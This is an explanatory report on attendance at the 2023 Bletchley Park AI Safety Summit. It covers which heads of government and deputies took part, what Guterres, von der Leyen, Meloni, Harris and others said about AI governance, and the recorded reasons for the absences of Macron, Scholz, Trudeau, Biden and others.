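# World leaders at the 2023 Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit: who came, who stayed away and what it meant

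## The summit and the different ways of attending it

The British government hosted the AI Safety Summit, an international meeting on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence, on 1 and 2 November 2023. It took place at Bletchley Park, the estate north of London where Alan Turing and other codebreakers worked on the German Enigma cipher during the Second World War. Around 150 people came from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society groups. The summit was the first of its kind, and South Korea and France agreed to host the next ones.

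Giorgia Meloni of Italy was the only head of government from another Group of Seven (G7) country to come in person. Joe Biden of the United States, Emmanuel Macron of France, Olaf Scholz of Germany and Justin Trudeau of Canada did not come, and some commentators took this as a sign of weak support. Judging that claim requires a clear record of who attended and how, because governments took part in several different ways and officials and reporters often used "leaders" to cover all of them.

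### Purpose and format

Six days before the summit opened, Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, explained why he had called it. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) argued that governments had no shared understanding of the risks and could not hope to address them together without one. He wanted a first international statement on the nature of the risks, and he proposed an expert panel, inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, to report on the state of the science. At that point only the developers were testing their own models for safety, and he wanted governments to work with them on it. He had invited China, knowing that some people would object, because he thought a serious strategy had to at least try to engage every leading AI power.

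The summit dealt with "frontier AI", the government's term for highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day. *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government's introduction to the event, singled out two dangers. The first was misuse, such as an attacker using a model to help with a biological or cyber attack, and the second was loss of control over advanced systems that should follow human values and intentions. Officials left bias, misinformation and mass automation mainly to existing international processes.

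They also meant the meeting to be small, with around 100 participants from "a small number of countries". Attendance was higher than planned. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) gives a figure of approximately 150, while South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT, in *MSIT announces the results of the Ministry's attendance* (2023), counted 140 at the ministerial meetings. Most of the world's governments were still not invited, so their absence has no bearing on how well Sunak did.

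On 1 November, 28 countries and the European Union agreed to the summit's main text, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). They recognised a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or unintentional, from the most capable models. They resolved to identify shared risks, build a common scientific understanding of them and develop policies to match, while accepting that national approaches might differ. The declaration created no regulator or binding rules.

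On 1 November ministers met company representatives and researchers. The UK government's programme, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), lists an opening plenary, eight roundtables and a panel on education. Ministers from other countries chaired some of the roundtables. The UK government's summaries of that day's roundtables, *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), show that François-Philippe Champagne, Canada's innovation minister, led the discussion of misuse and Josephine Teo, Singapore's communications minister, led the one on loss of control.

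On 2 November Sunak chaired a much smaller meeting while Michelle Donelan, his technology secretary, reconvened the ministers. According to a preview in The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, governments and international bodies would first discuss priorities for the next five years among themselves. AI companies, academics and civil society groups would then join them for a session on testing models before release. Sunak's meeting had no name in the British programme, but people still use the one Lee Hsien Loong, Singapore's prime minister, gave it when he called it "our Leaders' session" in remarks reproduced by the Singapore Economic Development Board (2023).

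The British government announced the declaration on 1 November, a day before the leaders' session, in *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023). The United States, France, Germany and Canada had already agreed to it, so a head of government who missed the session was not withholding consent.

### Five kinds of participation

A government or organisation could appear in the record of the summit in any of five ways:

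- A head of government attends in person. This is the prime minister, chancellor or executive president who leads the country's government.
- A head of government joins by video, without travelling (remote participation).
- A deputy or minister represents the government. The country takes part, but it sends someone below its head.
- The head of an international body attends, speaking for an organisation and not for a national government.
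- The host names a government on the attendance list, without identifying anyone it sent.

For many of the governments at Bletchley, the only British record is the UK government's list of confirmed attendees, *AI Safety Summit* (2023). It includes 27 governments besides the host and seven multilateral organisations, but no individuals. Officials last updated it on 31 October, the day before the summit opened, so it shows who was due to come.

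The attendance list also doesn't match the declaration. Both cover 28 countries once the host is added to the list, but not the same 28. New Zealand is on the list but did not join the declaration until 23 October 2024, while Chile agreed the declaration in 2023 but is not on the list. In his closing address, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Sunak said that every nation represented had signed, which is hard to reconcile with New Zealand's presence on the list unless its delegation never arrived. A participant list that a Japanese ministry published on 7 November also includes New Zealand, but it names exactly the same governments as the British list and may be a copy.

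### Who took part in the leaders' session

Nine of the 27 guest governments had a part in the leaders' session, along with the host, the European Union and the United Nations.

| Government or body | Participant and office | Mode of attendance | Day |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom (host) | Rishi Sunak, prime minister | Head of government, in person | 2 November |
| Italy | Giorgia Meloni, prime minister | Head of government, in person | 2 November |
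| Japan | Fumio Kishida, prime minister | Head of government, by video | 2 November |
| South Korea | Yoon Suk Yeol, president | Head of government, by video | 2 November |
| Singapore | Lee Hsien Loong, prime minister | Head of government, by video | 2 November |
| United States | Kamala Harris, vice president | Deputy, in person | 2 November |
| Australia | Richard Marles, deputy prime minister and defence minister | Deputy, in person | 2 November |
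| France | Bruno Le Maire, economy and finance minister | Minister, in person | 2 November |
| Germany | Robert Habeck, economy and climate minister | Minister, in person | 2 November |
| Canada | François-Philippe Champagne, innovation minister | Minister, in person (seat in the session inferred) | 1 and 2 November |
| European Union | Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission | Head of an international body, in person | 2 November |
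| United Nations | António Guterres, secretary-general | Head of an international body, in person | 2 November |

Three leaders took part by video. Kishida joined online from his office, according to the Prime Minister's Office of Japan's *AI Safety Summit* (2023). Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced in *Prime Minister Lee Hsien Loong's Participation in the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that Lee would take part virtually at Sunak's invitation while Teo represented the country in person. Yoon spoke by video, according to the South Korean ministry and The Asia Business Daily's *Yoon Presents AI and Digital Directions to World Leaders*, while his science minister, Lee Jong-ho, came to Bletchley for the ministerial meetings.

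Canada's representative at the leaders' session is harder to identify, because neither the British nor the Canadian government stated who attended. Canada is one of the eleven parties to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the statement from that session, but The National did not name it among the expected participants. Champagne was certainly at Bletchley. The Government of Canada's *Canada helps shape global dialogue on the responsible and safe use* (2023) describes a two-day visit, and the British government's closing press release quotes him for Canada.

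Trudeau was in Ottawa that day. Canada's Prime Minister's Office, in *Prime Minister's itinerary for Thursday, November 2, 2023* (2023), listed a sustainable finance forum, a meeting with the Swiss president, Alain Berset, Question Period in parliament and unspecified "private meetings". One of those private meetings could have been a video call to Bletchley, but none of these accounts says he joined one, and The National named only Japan, South Korea and Singapore as expected to join by video, so Champagne is much more likely to have represented Canada.

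No other head of government appears in any account of the session, in person or by video. Some ministers and officials from the remaining 18 governments on the list appear in other countries' reports of bilateral talks, and others do not appear at all.

### The G7 count

Three of the seven G7 heads of government took part in the summit. Sunak, as host, and Italy's prime minister attended in person, and Japan's prime minister joined by video. The United States, France, Germany and Canada each sent a deputy or a minister.

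Meloni was the only visiting G7 leader to attend in person, but the other five guest governments from the G7 also took part in the summit and agreed to the declaration. The three guest countries from outside the G7 were represented at a somewhat higher level, since the heads of government of South Korea and Singapore joined by video and Australia sent its deputy prime minister. Across all nine guest countries, one head of government attended in person, three joined by video, and five governments sent a deputy leader or minister.

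### Cases that strain the categories

The categories are based on rank, which is only a rough guide to a visitor's authority. Harris counts as a deputy, as would a junior minister reading out a prepared text, but she had more authority than such a minister would. American voters had elected her on the same ticket as Biden, and she was next in line for his office. At Bletchley, Sunak said that he, "along with" Harris, had decided to create British and American AI safety institutes.

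Von der Leyen led the European Commission, the EU's executive, rather than a state. British officials seem to have been unsure how to classify it. They put the Commission under "multilateral organisations" on the attendance list, but the European Union appears among the "countries represented" in the declaration, with a note that "countries" includes international organisations acting within their powers. The EU is also a party to the safety-testing statement. The United Nations is a party to neither text, so Guterres could support the summit, as he did the planned scientific report, but he committed no government. It is reasonable to count both leaders as heads of international bodies, as long as they are not included in a total of national leaders.

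King Charles, who is Britain's head of state but not its head of government, sent a video address for the opening on 1 November. He does not belong in any row of the table, although he outranked everyone in it by protocol. He is also head of state of Canada, Australia and New Zealand, but his message does not mean that those countries attended at the highest level.

Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, is the hardest attendee to classify. *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reported that he spoke at the opening plenary on the first day. Accounts of the second day conflict. AFP's *Political and tech leaders tackle AI safety at inaugural summit* (2023) reported that China was not invited to the more sensitive discussions on 2 November. A day later, Wu's ministry said he had been present at a ministerial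 meeting on 2 November, according to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023). Britain had not listed China among that day's "like-minded" participants, Wu was missing from the official handshakes and the group photograph, and a British spokesperson declined to comment on individual countries.

Both accounts can be true. Donelan's ministerial meeting ran alongside the leaders' session, and a vice-minister would naturally have gone there. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, had said on 1 November that China might not belong in some sessions for like-minded countries. Wu probably attended ministerial talks on both days and did not sit in the leaders' session, despite the Reuters headline, but neither government has published a seating list to confirm this.

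The group photograph from 2 November shows how loosely the word "leaders" was used. AFP named eight people in its caption. Sunak, the host, and Meloni led national governments, von der Leyen and Guterres led international bodies, and Le Maire, Habeck, Harris and Marles were deputies or ministers. The Reuters caption in the Oman Observer's *At UK's AI Summit developers and govts agree on testing* (2023) gave the same eight names "and others", so a few people in the picture remain unidentified. The UK government's closing press release, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, published the same day, used "world leaders" for every government party to the testing statement. The Chair's Summary used the more precise wording "world leaders and their deputies".

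The South Korean ministry went further than the British and reported "ten heads of state" at the session. It named six people, including Harris, Guterres and von der Leyen, but only Yoon was a head of state. Adding Harris, Guterres and von der Leyen to the five heads of government in the table makes eight, so the ministry must have also counted at least two of the deputies and ministers to reach ten.

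## What the leaders who took part said

Sunak held most of the leaders' session behind closed doors. *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 2, 2023* (Green, 2023), a set of notes for the American press corps, describes its first minutes. Sunak praised American AI initiatives, Harris sat to his right without speaking, and the press then left.

The public record of what the leaders said is uneven. The United Nations published the full text of Guterres's statement. The European Commission published von der Leyen's remarks "as prepared", so she may have said something different in the room. The White House transcribed a speech that Harris gave in London on 1 November and her answers to reporters at Bletchley the next day, but not what she told the other leaders. Meloni's words come from press reports, Lee's from a Facebook post and Kishida's from a newspaper's one-line summary.

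The leaders all talked about AI safety, but they meant different things by it, and most had a different institution in mind to take charge of it.

### Guterres and the United Nations

Guterres (2023), in *Secretary-General's Statement at the UK AI Safety Summit*, argued that the risks of AI required new solutions but no new principles, because governments already had the principles they needed in the UN Charter and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. He added that more than 100 sets of ethical principles for AI already existed, and that they largely agreed that AI systems should be reliable, transparent and accountable, and that humans should oversee them and be able to shut them down. He said global oversight was lacking, and he expected "incoherence and gaps" without it.

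Governments that agree they want reliable AI systems can still disagree about how reliable a model must be before its developer releases it, or about who should check. At Bletchley, Guterres set out three areas for action without trying to settle such questions, and left the design of the institutions to a new advisory body.

The first area was present threats. He said that over the previous year companies had released powerful models "with little consideration for the safety and security of users". Each release raised the risk that criminals or terrorists would misuse the technology, that it would undermine security or the integrity of information or develop in unintended directions, or that people would lose control of it.

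His second area was long-term harm, which included disruption to jobs and economies, the loss of cultural diversity through biased algorithms, new weapons, the malicious combination of AI with biotechnology, and threats to democracy from manipulation and surveillance. He also worried that concentrating AI in a few countries and companies would raise geopolitical tensions, and pointed out that nearly all advanced AI chips came from "one of the most geopolitically sensitive places on earth", presumably Taiwan. This grouping is unusual, since many people would consider job losses a nearer problem than loss of control.

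The third area was inequality, which Guterres called a reality, not a risk. He cited a recent report in which no African country ranked among the top 50 for AI preparedness and 21 of the 25 lowest scorers were African. UNRIC's *Secretary-General*, a summary by the UN's information centre for Western Europe, attributes the report to Oxford Insights, a British consultancy. Guterres thought AI could help poorer countries with budgeting, health care, education and drought forecasting, but only if they had access to the technology and to the data and digital infrastructure behind it.

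He had launched the advisory body a week earlier, with members from governments, business, the technology community, civil society and universities. It was to deliver preliminary recommendations by the end of 2023 on international cooperation, scientific consensus and making AI work for all of humanity. These would feed into the Global Digital Compact, an agreement he hoped heads of state would adopt at a UN summit in September 2024. He wanted the body "at the centre of a global network of science-based action", linking the work of the EU and the G7. He said Britain's planned report on the state of the science could inform the UN's work. But the body could only advise, so the global oversight he asked for would still depend on governments.

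### Von der Leyen and the European AI Office

Von der Leyen stayed closest to the summit's subject. Her prepared text, the European Commission's *Remarks of President von der Leyen* (2023), has a part for each of the day's two sessions. In the first part she drew lessons from older technologies, and in the second she outlined a system of governance based on them.

She took her first lesson from atomic energy. Quantum physics led to both nuclear power and the bomb, and she concluded from this that society needs independent scientists with the resources to evaluate risks and the freedom to call them out. She did not explain how the conclusion follows, but she may have meant the history as a warning, since the physicists who built the first bombs worked under military secrecy.

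She argued that flying became very safe because the aviation industry learned systematically from its mistakes. Airlines and manufacturers treat reporting an error as responsible behaviour, investigators publish their findings, and the industry acts on their recommendations. She wanted worldwide safety standards for AI that worked in a similar way. She also used cybersecurity to show the value of speed, because organisations that share warnings quickly can stop an attack from spreading.

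Behind the last two lessons was a technical claim, that "complex algorithms can never be exhaustively tested". If that is right, a model can pass every test before release and still fail afterwards, and developers must be ready to act quickly both before and after they put it on the market. Sunak had devoted the second session largely to testing before release. Von der Leyen supported testing, but half of the framework she proposed there deals with what testing misses. It had four pillars:

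- An independent scientific community, with public funding and access to the best supercomputers, evaluates AI systems.
- Countries agree on procedures and standards for testing AI safety.
- Developers and authorities report and follow up every significant incident that errors or misuse cause.
- "Trusted flaggers" feed an international system of alerts. EU law already used this term for expert organisations whose reports of illegal content online platforms must handle first.

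The EU was already acting on the first pillar by giving start-ups and testers access to its public supercomputers Lumi, in Finland, and Leonardo, in Italy. The other three pillars required countries and companies to agree to new duties.

She then said that companies should carry more responsibility as their models become more capable and more risky. But because public authorities are "ultimately responsible for the safety and security of citizens", she argued, they needed binding rules and powers to intervene as a backstop to self-regulation. She compared such rules to guardrails on a motorway, which keep traffic on the road without blocking it.

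Von der Leyen's example was the AI Act, the EU's planned law on artificial intelligence, which was in the last stages of negotiation. Legislators were discussing whether the act should create a European AI Office to oversee the most advanced models. She said the office could contribute to standards and testing, act on alerts and make sure that developers took responsibility, and that it would enforce common rules in all 27 member states. She also wanted it to cooperate with the new British and American safety institutes. The partnership would have been uneven, because the institutes were set up to test models and develop standards, while the office would also have legal powers.

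### Meloni and the future of work

Meloni's address is the hardest to reconstruct. The Italian Government (2023) published notices of her attendance and her meeting with Sunak, but they don't include anything she told the summit. The fullest English account is *Commitment to overcome Middle East crisis* in Il Globo, an Italian newspaper in Australia. Italy News Online's *Italy to host AI conference during G7 Presidency* has nearly the same statements and reports that she announced the conference while addressing the summit. Realnews Magazine's *Italy to host 1st G7 summit on AI in 2024* (2023), a reprinted Xinhua story, quotes her at a press briefing there, asking for technology "that guarantees both inclusion and equality". Some of the words the press attributed to her that day may therefore come from the briefing rather than the address.

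The reports agree on the substance of Meloni's remarks. She saw great opportunities in AI and "enormous risks too", including opaque decision-making, discrimination, intrusion into private life and crime. As examples of crime, she said people could use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to help produce weapons, cause biological harm by low-tech means, mount cyberattacks and write more personal phishing messages. These criminal uses fall within what the British government meant by misuse of frontier AI.

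Italian prime minister Giorgia Meloni's main concern was work. She warned that if AI developed without rules, the labour market might need fewer and fewer people, with "very serious consequences for the fair distribution of wealth". She announced that Italy would hold an international conference on AI and work in Rome during its G7 presidency in 2024 and invite scholars, managers and experts from around the world.

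Meloni's stated purpose for that conference was that AI should help workers, not replace them, and improve their conditions and prospects. The Italian wording appears in *Il mio canto libero* (2023), an opinion piece in the labour-studies bulletin Bollettino ADAPT. Il Globo mistranslated it as saying that AI should help workers and not replace them "instead of improving their conditions and prospects". *Il mio canto libero* also quotes her as saying that Italy's first priority for the coming years was to keep AI centred on people and under human control.

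Meloni held separate talks with Sunak that morning. According to the Italian Government's *President Meloni meets with Prime Minister Sunak at AI Safety Summit* (2023), they discussed the Middle East and migration, and she confirmed that AI would be a central theme of Italy's G7 presidency.

The UK Government's *PM meeting with Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni* (2023) also mentions Ukraine, the risks of AI and Sunak's support for Italy's plans for AI at the G7. None of this shows what she said in the leaders' session.

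### Harris and harms already occurring

Harris gave her main speech outside the summit, at the US embassy in London on 1 November, and some commentators saw it as competing with the host. The White House published a transcript, *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

Harris began with the dangers that most concerned the summit's organisers, such as AI-enabled cyberattacks on a new scale and biological weapons designed with AI's help. People called these threats existential because they could endanger humanity's survival, and Harris agreed that they were profound and required global action. But she argued that other threats were already causing harm and also felt existential to the people they affected. Her examples were an elderly man who loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit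 deepfakes, and a young father in prison because facial recognition misidentified him. She also considered it existential for democracy when the public can no longer tell fact from fiction.

Harris therefore defined AI safety as having to cover "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity as a whole to threats to individuals, communities and institutions. Her argument depends on stretching the word "existential". A wrongful imprisonment can ruin a life without endangering the human species, and someone who gives priority to preventing extinction could accept all of her examples and still rank them lower. But her conclusion does not need the wider meaning, because a government can have a duty to prevent both wrongful imprisonment and catastrophe, and she did not ask anyone to stop trying to prevent catastrophe.

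Harris's remarks in the closed sessions are less certain, because Green's account of them is a White House official's preview of what she planned to say. The official told reporters that she would raise the full spectrum of risks in the first session, along with discriminatory algorithms used by lenders, landlords and medical professionals. In the second, she would press companies to put the wellbeing of customers and the stability of democracies above profit.

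Harris gave her own account afterwards, in The White House's *Remarks by Vice President Harris in Press Gaggle* (2023). She told reporters that part of the American role in the meetings had been "to require" some appreciation of the full spectrum of risks. When a reporter asked whether the other leaders now understood this better, she replied that the American voice had been "significant" and spoke about giving civil society an equal place at the table, but she named no leader who had changed position. She also said that most leaders counted misinformation and disinformation among their biggest concerns. Asked what governments could do about it before the 2024 elections, she promised to do everything possible but gave no specific measure.

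### Kishida and Lee

Much less is on record from the leaders who joined by video. The Japan Times (2023) reported that Kishida referred to the G7's joint statement of 30 October on the Hiroshima AI Process, the group's effort under Japan's presidency to agree on common guidance for AI. The same article lists Trudeau as attending, but according to his itinerary he was in Ottawa, so the article is not a reliable guide to the whole session.

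Lee spoke about Singapore's approach to developing and using AI. In the Facebook post that the Singapore Economic Development Board reproduced, he wrote that AI systems needed "human context and human values", whether they drove cars or helped doctors make diagnoses. He mentioned AI Verify, Singapore's toolkit for testing AI systems, and welcomed cooperation with Britain's new safety institute.

### Where the speakers differed

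British officials had kept the agenda narrow, but Harris brought back bias and misinformation, Meloni brought back automation, and Guterres added global inequality. None of them denied the dangers of frontier AI, but they wanted a broader definition of safety than the host did. Von der Leyen, by contrast, concentrated on how to manage advanced models.

On binding rules, Harris was closer to von der Leyen than the difference between American and European law might suggest. The Biden administration had obtained voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, such as reporting vulnerabilities and keeping models secure. In London Harris called these "an initial step" and argued that without regulation and strong oversight some companies would put profit first. She wanted Congress to pass laws on AI safety and privacy, and noted that existing consumer-protection law already applied to AI companies.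 Biden's executive order, issued that week, would also require developers to give the government their safety test results. The two leaders differed more in what they could deliver, because the EU's law was close to adoption, while a later president could revoke Biden's order and Congress had yet to act.

Guterres asked for "frameworks" and global oversight without saying whether they should be binding. Meloni warned against AI without rules, but the reports of her remarks do not show whether she wanted voluntary or binding ones. Her industry minister, Adolfo Urso, called at Bletchley for binding rules on complex systems and cited Biden and the EU as examples, according to Business24, an Italian business channel. A week later, Meloni told an Italian government committee that writing rules "does not mean working against companies", according to Decode39's *Meloni vows to address AI ethics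 as Italy takes G-7 lead*. The G7 code of conduct that came out of the process Kishida promoted was voluntary.

The speakers tended to favour institutions or processes tied to their own jobs. Guterres proposed a UN body and von der Leyen an EU office. Kishida pointed to a G7 process that Japan had led, and Meloni to a conference that Italy would host as the next G7 president. Harris hoped that American domestic policy would "serve as a model for global policy", with national institutes working together. Lee named no lead institution in his published remarks. The plans could coexist, and the speakers allowed for one another's. None of them is on record as suggesting that the summit itself should become the main forum.

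The UN advisory body published its final report in September 2024. In August 2025 the General Assembly created an international scientific panel on AI, one of the report's main recommendations. The European Commission set up the AI Office in early 2024. The AI Act, which entered into force that August, made the office responsible for supervising general-purpose models, with power to fine their providers from August 2026 under the Act's timetable.

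Meloni's conference seems never to have taken place in the form she announced. At a news conference in January 2024, she said she still wanted a special session on AI before the G7 leaders met in June (Vagnoni, Fonte and Balmer, *Africa, AI to be key G7 issues for Italy, Meloni says*). In May, in *President Meloni's video message to the AI Seoul Summit* (Italian Government, 2024), she promised a G7 action plan on AI in the labour market. Labour ministers agreed on that plan in Cagliari on 13 September 2024, in the G7's *Towards an Inclusive Human-Centered Approach for New Challenges* (2024). The non-binding plan offers governments policy options such as retraining, support for displaced workers and monitoring of AI's effects on jobs. The ministers also noted that there was limited evidence so far of a net loss of jobs. In December 2025, the G7 labour ministers (2025) followed the plan with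 a compendium of best practices for adopting AI at work.

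## Which leaders stayed away, and the reasons on record

Nearly every head of government missed the Bletchley summit, and most of those absences are not significant. An absence is notable only if the host invited the leader or people had good reason to expect that leader to come. Only six of the EU's 27 member states had an invitation by early September, according to *AI Safety Summit attendees*, an article on the British technology news site UKTN. Poland and Sweden were not among the six, so their prime ministers' absence can hardly be read as a snub to Sunak.

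A leader may miss a summit by declining the invitation, by accepting and then cancelling, or by arranging from the start to send a deputy, which is routine in diplomacy. Cancelling is the most awkward for the host because it breaks a promise.

Britain did not publish its invitations, so it is hard to tell which of these happened at Bletchley. Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs confirmed that Sunak had invited Lee and said the invitation followed a strategic partnership the two countries had launched that September. For Biden, Macron, Scholz and Trudeau, the evidence is press reporting. Bloomberg News' *Sunak's AI Guest List Risks Falling Short as Leaders Hold Back* (2023) reported that Sunak had hoped to bring the heads of the most powerful nations face to face with technology executives. Those nations would include the G7.

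### The two weeks before the summit

On 17 October, the BBC reported that Scholz might turn down his invitation and that other leaders might then do the same. Sunak's official spokesman responded that the summit would "bring together the right group of individuals", according to LBC's *No 10 insists it is 'confident' in AI summit* (2023). He refused to speculate about Scholz and left it to other countries to announce whom they were sending.

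On 21 October, Bloomberg reported that Scholz and Trudeau would join Biden in staying away, while Macron and Kishida had yet to decide. Meloni was the only G7 leader besides Sunak who had signed up. Bloomberg cited people familiar with the plans, who spoke anonymously because the plans were not final and said that every invited country would send senior representatives. Some of the details did change. Von der Leyen, whose attendance had been in doubt because of the war between Israel and Hamas, came, and Kishida joined by video. Scholz, Trudeau and Biden stayed away, as Bloomberg had reported.

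The British government told Bloomberg that "international representation will vary by country" and that hosts of such summits do not normally confirm attendees so far ahead. It said it was "confident the right people will be there", but had not named them.

On 23 October, UKTN still described Macron as likely to attend. By 26 October, his office had announced a trip to Kazakhstan on 1 November and Uzbekistan on 2 November, according to Kun.uz's *Emmanuel Macron to visit Uzbekistan* (2023).

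On 30 October, two days before the summit opened, Sunak's spokesman still could not give reporters an updated guest list. The White House had already confirmed that Harris would come in Biden's place, and journalists thought Trudeau, Macron and Scholz were unlikely to attend. Asked whether Sunak felt snubbed by his counterparts, the spokesman replied "No, not at all" (Wingate, 2023, *Downing Street denies AI summit being snubbed by world leaders*). He said Britain had brought together the right experts and businesses, "and indeed world leaders and representatives", a phrase that also covered governments sending someone other than their leader.

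When a reporter asked whether Britain had upgraded its invitation to Beijing, the spokesman would not go into "the ins and outs of invite lists", but said that Britain had "always sought to have the right level of representation".

The denial from Sunak's spokesman is weak evidence either way. Any host would have said the same two days before a summit, and the spokesman could describe how Sunak felt but not what Scholz or Macron intended.

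Yoon's office announced on 1 November, the day the summit opened, that he would take part by video, according to The Korea Times' *Yoon to attend global AI Safety Summit by videoconference* (2023).

### Emmanuel Macron

Of the four G7 leaders who took no part, reporters had most expected to see Macron, but he was abroad on both days. On 1 November he held talks in Astana with Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev. *Kazakhstan and France Strengthen Bilateral Relations Following Macron's Official Visit* (Government of Kazakhstan, 2023) describes the trip as his first official visit to the country. He also took questions from students at a university there, in a session whose transcript the French government published. He then travelled to Samarkand to meet Uzbekistan's president, Shavkat Mirziyoyev.

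Macron travelled to Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan with a large delegation that included French industry, and in Astana the French and Kazakh governments pledged to cooperate on minerals and the nuclear fuel cycle, according to World Nuclear News' *Agreements, declarations mark Macron visits to Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan*. Officials rarely arrange visits to two presidents, with economic forums for companies, in a matter of days, so his staff were probably planning the trip while the British press still thought he might come to Bletchley. It is not known which event was in his diary first.

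Le Maire went to Bletchley in Macron's place. Macron's office said he was going to Central Asia to support the two countries' reforms and independence, and to build economic ties in areas such as energy and raw materials. But he is not known to have given the trip as his reason for missing the summit.

### Olaf Scholz

Scholz's absence was the first to be rumoured and is the hardest to explain. He visited Nigeria and Ghana from 29 to 31 October. Fatigue may have made another journey unattractive, but the trip ended two days before the leaders' session and did not prevent him from going. Neither Bloomberg's sources nor the German officials who later briefed parliament mentioned a competing engagement on 2 November.

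Germany sent a more senior delegation than Bloomberg had reported. Bloomberg named only Volker Wissing, the digital minister. He attended, but Habeck, the economy and climate minister, also went to the leaders' session as vice-chancellor, so Germany, like Australia, was represented by its deputy head of government. Anna Christmann, an official responsible for the digital economy and start-ups at Habeck's ministry, told a parliamentary committee on 15 November that he had represented the chancellor, according to the minutes in the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 49. Sitzung* (2023).

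Officials who had travelled with Habeck or worked on the summit told the committee that he had raised open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and modify. He called it a double-edged sword, because openness has benefits but can also give attackers a way in. He also pressed for the leaders' summary to open with a mention of AI's opportunities. Christmann praised Britain for starting the process and for bringing together "really relevant" representatives, but she did not tell the committee why Scholz had stayed at home.

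### Justin Trudeau

Canada announced before the summit that Minister Champagne would attend. The advisory of 30 October, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Minister Champagne to attend the AI Safety Summit in the United Kingdom* (2023), named no one else. Around the same time, unnamed sources suggested that Trudeau might join the second day by video, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk to Attend Rishi Sunak's AI Safety Summit*.

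Trudeau spent both days in Canada. On 1 November he was due at a meeting of his party's members of parliament in Ottawa and then at an economic summit in Toronto, according to the Canadian Prime Minister's Office (2023). The office also announced a meeting with Palestinian Canadian families who had lost relatives in Gaza. On 2 November he was in Ottawa.

On 3 November Trudeau went to Washington for the first leaders' summit of the Americas Partnership for Economic Prosperity, a group of 12 countries in the western hemisphere that Biden had set up to promote trade and investment. He could still have gone to Britain first, though the trip would have been tiring, because the leaders' session at Bletchley ended the day before and Washington was then four hours behind London. His other engagements were mostly ordinary domestic ones, such as Question Period, which prime ministers often miss for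 summits abroad.

A December 2023 commentary in The Japan Times mistakenly lists Trudeau among those who attended. The Government of Canada credited only Champagne when it reported on the summit on 3 November. The mistake may come from the British statement on safety testing, which referred to "world leaders representing" Canada and the other parties, but this is a guess.

It is harder to rule out that Trudeau joined by video, given what the unnamed sources had said, but it is unlikely. When South Korea and Britain held the next leaders' session in May 2024, his office announced his virtual participation the same day and named the other participants. It made no such announcement about Bletchley.

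### Joe Biden

None of the reports from the fortnight before the summit treated Biden as a likely guest. Bloomberg reported on 21 October that he would stay away and that Harris was expected to come with Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary. There is no sign that Biden had ever agreed to attend, so it would be wrong to say he pulled out. Harris took his place at the leaders' session. LBC's *Who is and is not coming to the AI Safety Summit?* (2023) reported that she planned to attend only on Thursday, 2 November.

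Biden was in Minneapolis on 1 November, where he spoke at a campaign reception. The next day he met two presidents at the White House, Luis Abinader of the Dominican Republic at noon and Gabriel Boric of Chile in the afternoon, according to the schedule in *Pool Reports of November 2, 2023* (Bush, 2023). Both were in Washington for the Americas Partnership summit that Biden was hosting on 3 November. The White House's *Statement from Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre on the Bilateral Meeting* (2023) says he and Boric planned to discuss the summit.

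Biden was less free to travel than Trudeau because he was hosting in Washington and his guests were already arriving. A video appearance would have been easier, since his first scheduled item on 2 November was his daily intelligence briefing at 10 a.m. (2 p.m. at Bletchley), although a call during the British morning would have meant a very early start. The White House did not publicly cite a clash of dates when it announced Harris's visit.

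### Benjamin Netanyahu and Xi Jinping

Netanyahu is the only absent leader who, according to press reports, had planned to come. Bloomberg's sources said on 21 October that the Israeli prime minister had been due to attend but was now unlikely to because of the war in Gaza.

He may still have intended to join remotely. IBTimes UK, citing The Times, reported that Foreign Office officials had advised James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, to withdraw Netanyahu's invitation because even an appearance by video could distract from the summit. Cleverly and Donelan were angry at the advice, which they thought contradicted the government's support for Israel, and a source said they quickly rejected it. If that account is right, the invitation stood and Netanyahu did not use it. Israel remained on the British list of attending governments.

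It is uncertain whether Britain personally invited Chinese President Xi Jinping. Sunak's spokesman declined to comment on reports that it had. Bloomberg's sources said Xi would send delegates in his place, and he did. There is no evidence that anyone expected him to attend.

### How good the explanations are

An explanation counts as "stated" if the leader or the leader's office publicly gave it as the reason for missing the summit. It counts as a "competing engagement" if official records or pool reports show the leader was elsewhere, but nobody gave that as the reason. Any other explanation is conjecture, including motives that come only from unnamed sources.

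| Leader | Possible explanation | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Emmanuel Macron | Official visits to Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan on 1 and 2 November | Competing engagement |
| Joe Biden | Talks with two visiting presidents on 2 November, before hosting a summit on 3 November | Competing engagement |
| Justin Trudeau | Parliament and meetings in Ottawa on 2 November, then the Washington summit | Competing engagement, but easier to rearrange |
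| Olaf Scholz | Recent return from West Africa | Conjecture |
| Benjamin Netanyahu | The war in Gaza | Conjecture, though a very likely one |

None of the explanations counts as stated. Xi is not in the table because he was never expected and nobody offered a reason.

The competing engagements explain why the leaders did not travel, but not why they did not join by video. Kishida, Yoon and Lee took part remotely, and the reports about Trudeau and Netanyahu suggest that Britain was open to more video appearances. Macron, Biden and Trudeau may have had no free hour, or may have thought that sending a minister was more useful than appearing by video themselves, but their schedules don't show which.

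## What the absences were taken to signal

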